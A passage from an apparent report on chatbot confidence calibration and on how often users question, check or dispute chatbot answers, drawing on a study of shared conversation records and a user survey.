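| 0.8 | 70% right | 90% right |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of its answers at 0.6 confidence and 80% of those at 0.8 are right. But a person who wants at least an 80% chance of being right should accept a plausible answer at 0.6 and reject one at 0.8. Anyone who trusts the model more as its confidence rises will do the opposite. This could happen if the model's most confident errors are popular misconceptions, which also look plausible to people. Calibrating the model separately for plausible and implausible answers would fix the problem by letting people correctly combine its confidence with their own judgment.

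Each remedy requires information that developers of a general chatbot rarely have. To correct for how people weigh confidence, developers would need to know how much weight each person gives it, which varies and may change with experience. In the first example, a person who gave the exaggerated 94% full weight would put the chance that A is right at 87% instead of 63%. Users who discovered that answers marked 94% were right only 80% of the time might start to discount the display, which would undo the correction. The second remedy requires a record of what each person thought before seeing the model's answer.

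An adjusted number is also less useful for other decisions. Rules for when to check an answer or abstain depend on the actual probability that the answer is right, so a number designed to push one person towards the right choice would mislead someone using it to decide whether to look something up. A language model's explanation also influences what the reader thinks. The reader's opinion is then not independent evidence, so multiplying the odds would count some of the model's evidence twice.

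Calibrated confidence therefore seems the safer default for a chatbot with many kinds of users. An adjusted display makes more sense in a narrow setting, such as a single diagnostic task with trained staff, where developers can measure how people combine the model's confidence with their own judgement and test whether decisions improve.

### Checking in everyday conversations

Laboratory tasks may encourage checking by asking people to find the right answer and giving them a search tool. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or had agreed to let researchers collect, and used a language model to label each message. Of the 368,644 messages that replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% visibly questioned it, either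 by asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?") or by disputing it.

This figure is not the share of answers that people verify. It leaves out the final answer in a conversation if the user never replied, and the user may have acted on that answer. The records also don't show whether anyone clicked on a source or looked something up elsewhere. But the study counts asking a chatbot whether it is sure as checking, although this only sends the user back to the system that gave the answer. Biswas and Lin had one person review samples of the language model's labels, and the reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the disputing labels. They did not measure how many checking or disputing messages the model had missed.

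The most common checks may be missing from the records. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 regular chatbot users in the United States, who said they usually checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what other people had said. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Thirty-nine respondents said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the rest said they did at least some of the time. People may overstate how often they check, and "some of the time" could mean anything from rarely to nearly always.

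In the conversation records, users questioned answers only slightly more often when the answers expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of requests for evidence or confirmation to acceptances was 10% higher when the answer contained uncertain language. The ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4% higher. These are associations, and some of the extra questions may have come from users with harder problems, on which models also hedge more.

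The link between uncertain language and users' reactions also depended on the task. In conversations about technical problems, users asked for confirmation more often but disputed answers less often when the language was uncertain. Overall, the wording and other recorded features of an answer were poor predictors of whether the user would accept, check or dispute it (AUC 0.55). The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were slightly better predictors (AUC 0.59).

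Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. The average rate of 28.7% therefore covers a wide range, from conversations where users question almost every answer to those where they question very few.

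Users who want to check an answer often have no source to inspect. About 32% of the answers in the main sample contained language appealing to research, reports, experts or other authorities, but only 1.5% contained a link or other source that users could inspect. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the matches in a small sample were genuine appeals to authority. The second may be too low, because the saved conversations don't always preserve the sources users saw. Even if the true share of appeals to authority is nearer 21%, they greatly outnumber the sources in these records. Without a link, users have to search separately to check an answer, and the more effort that takes, the more doubt they need before it seems worthwhile.
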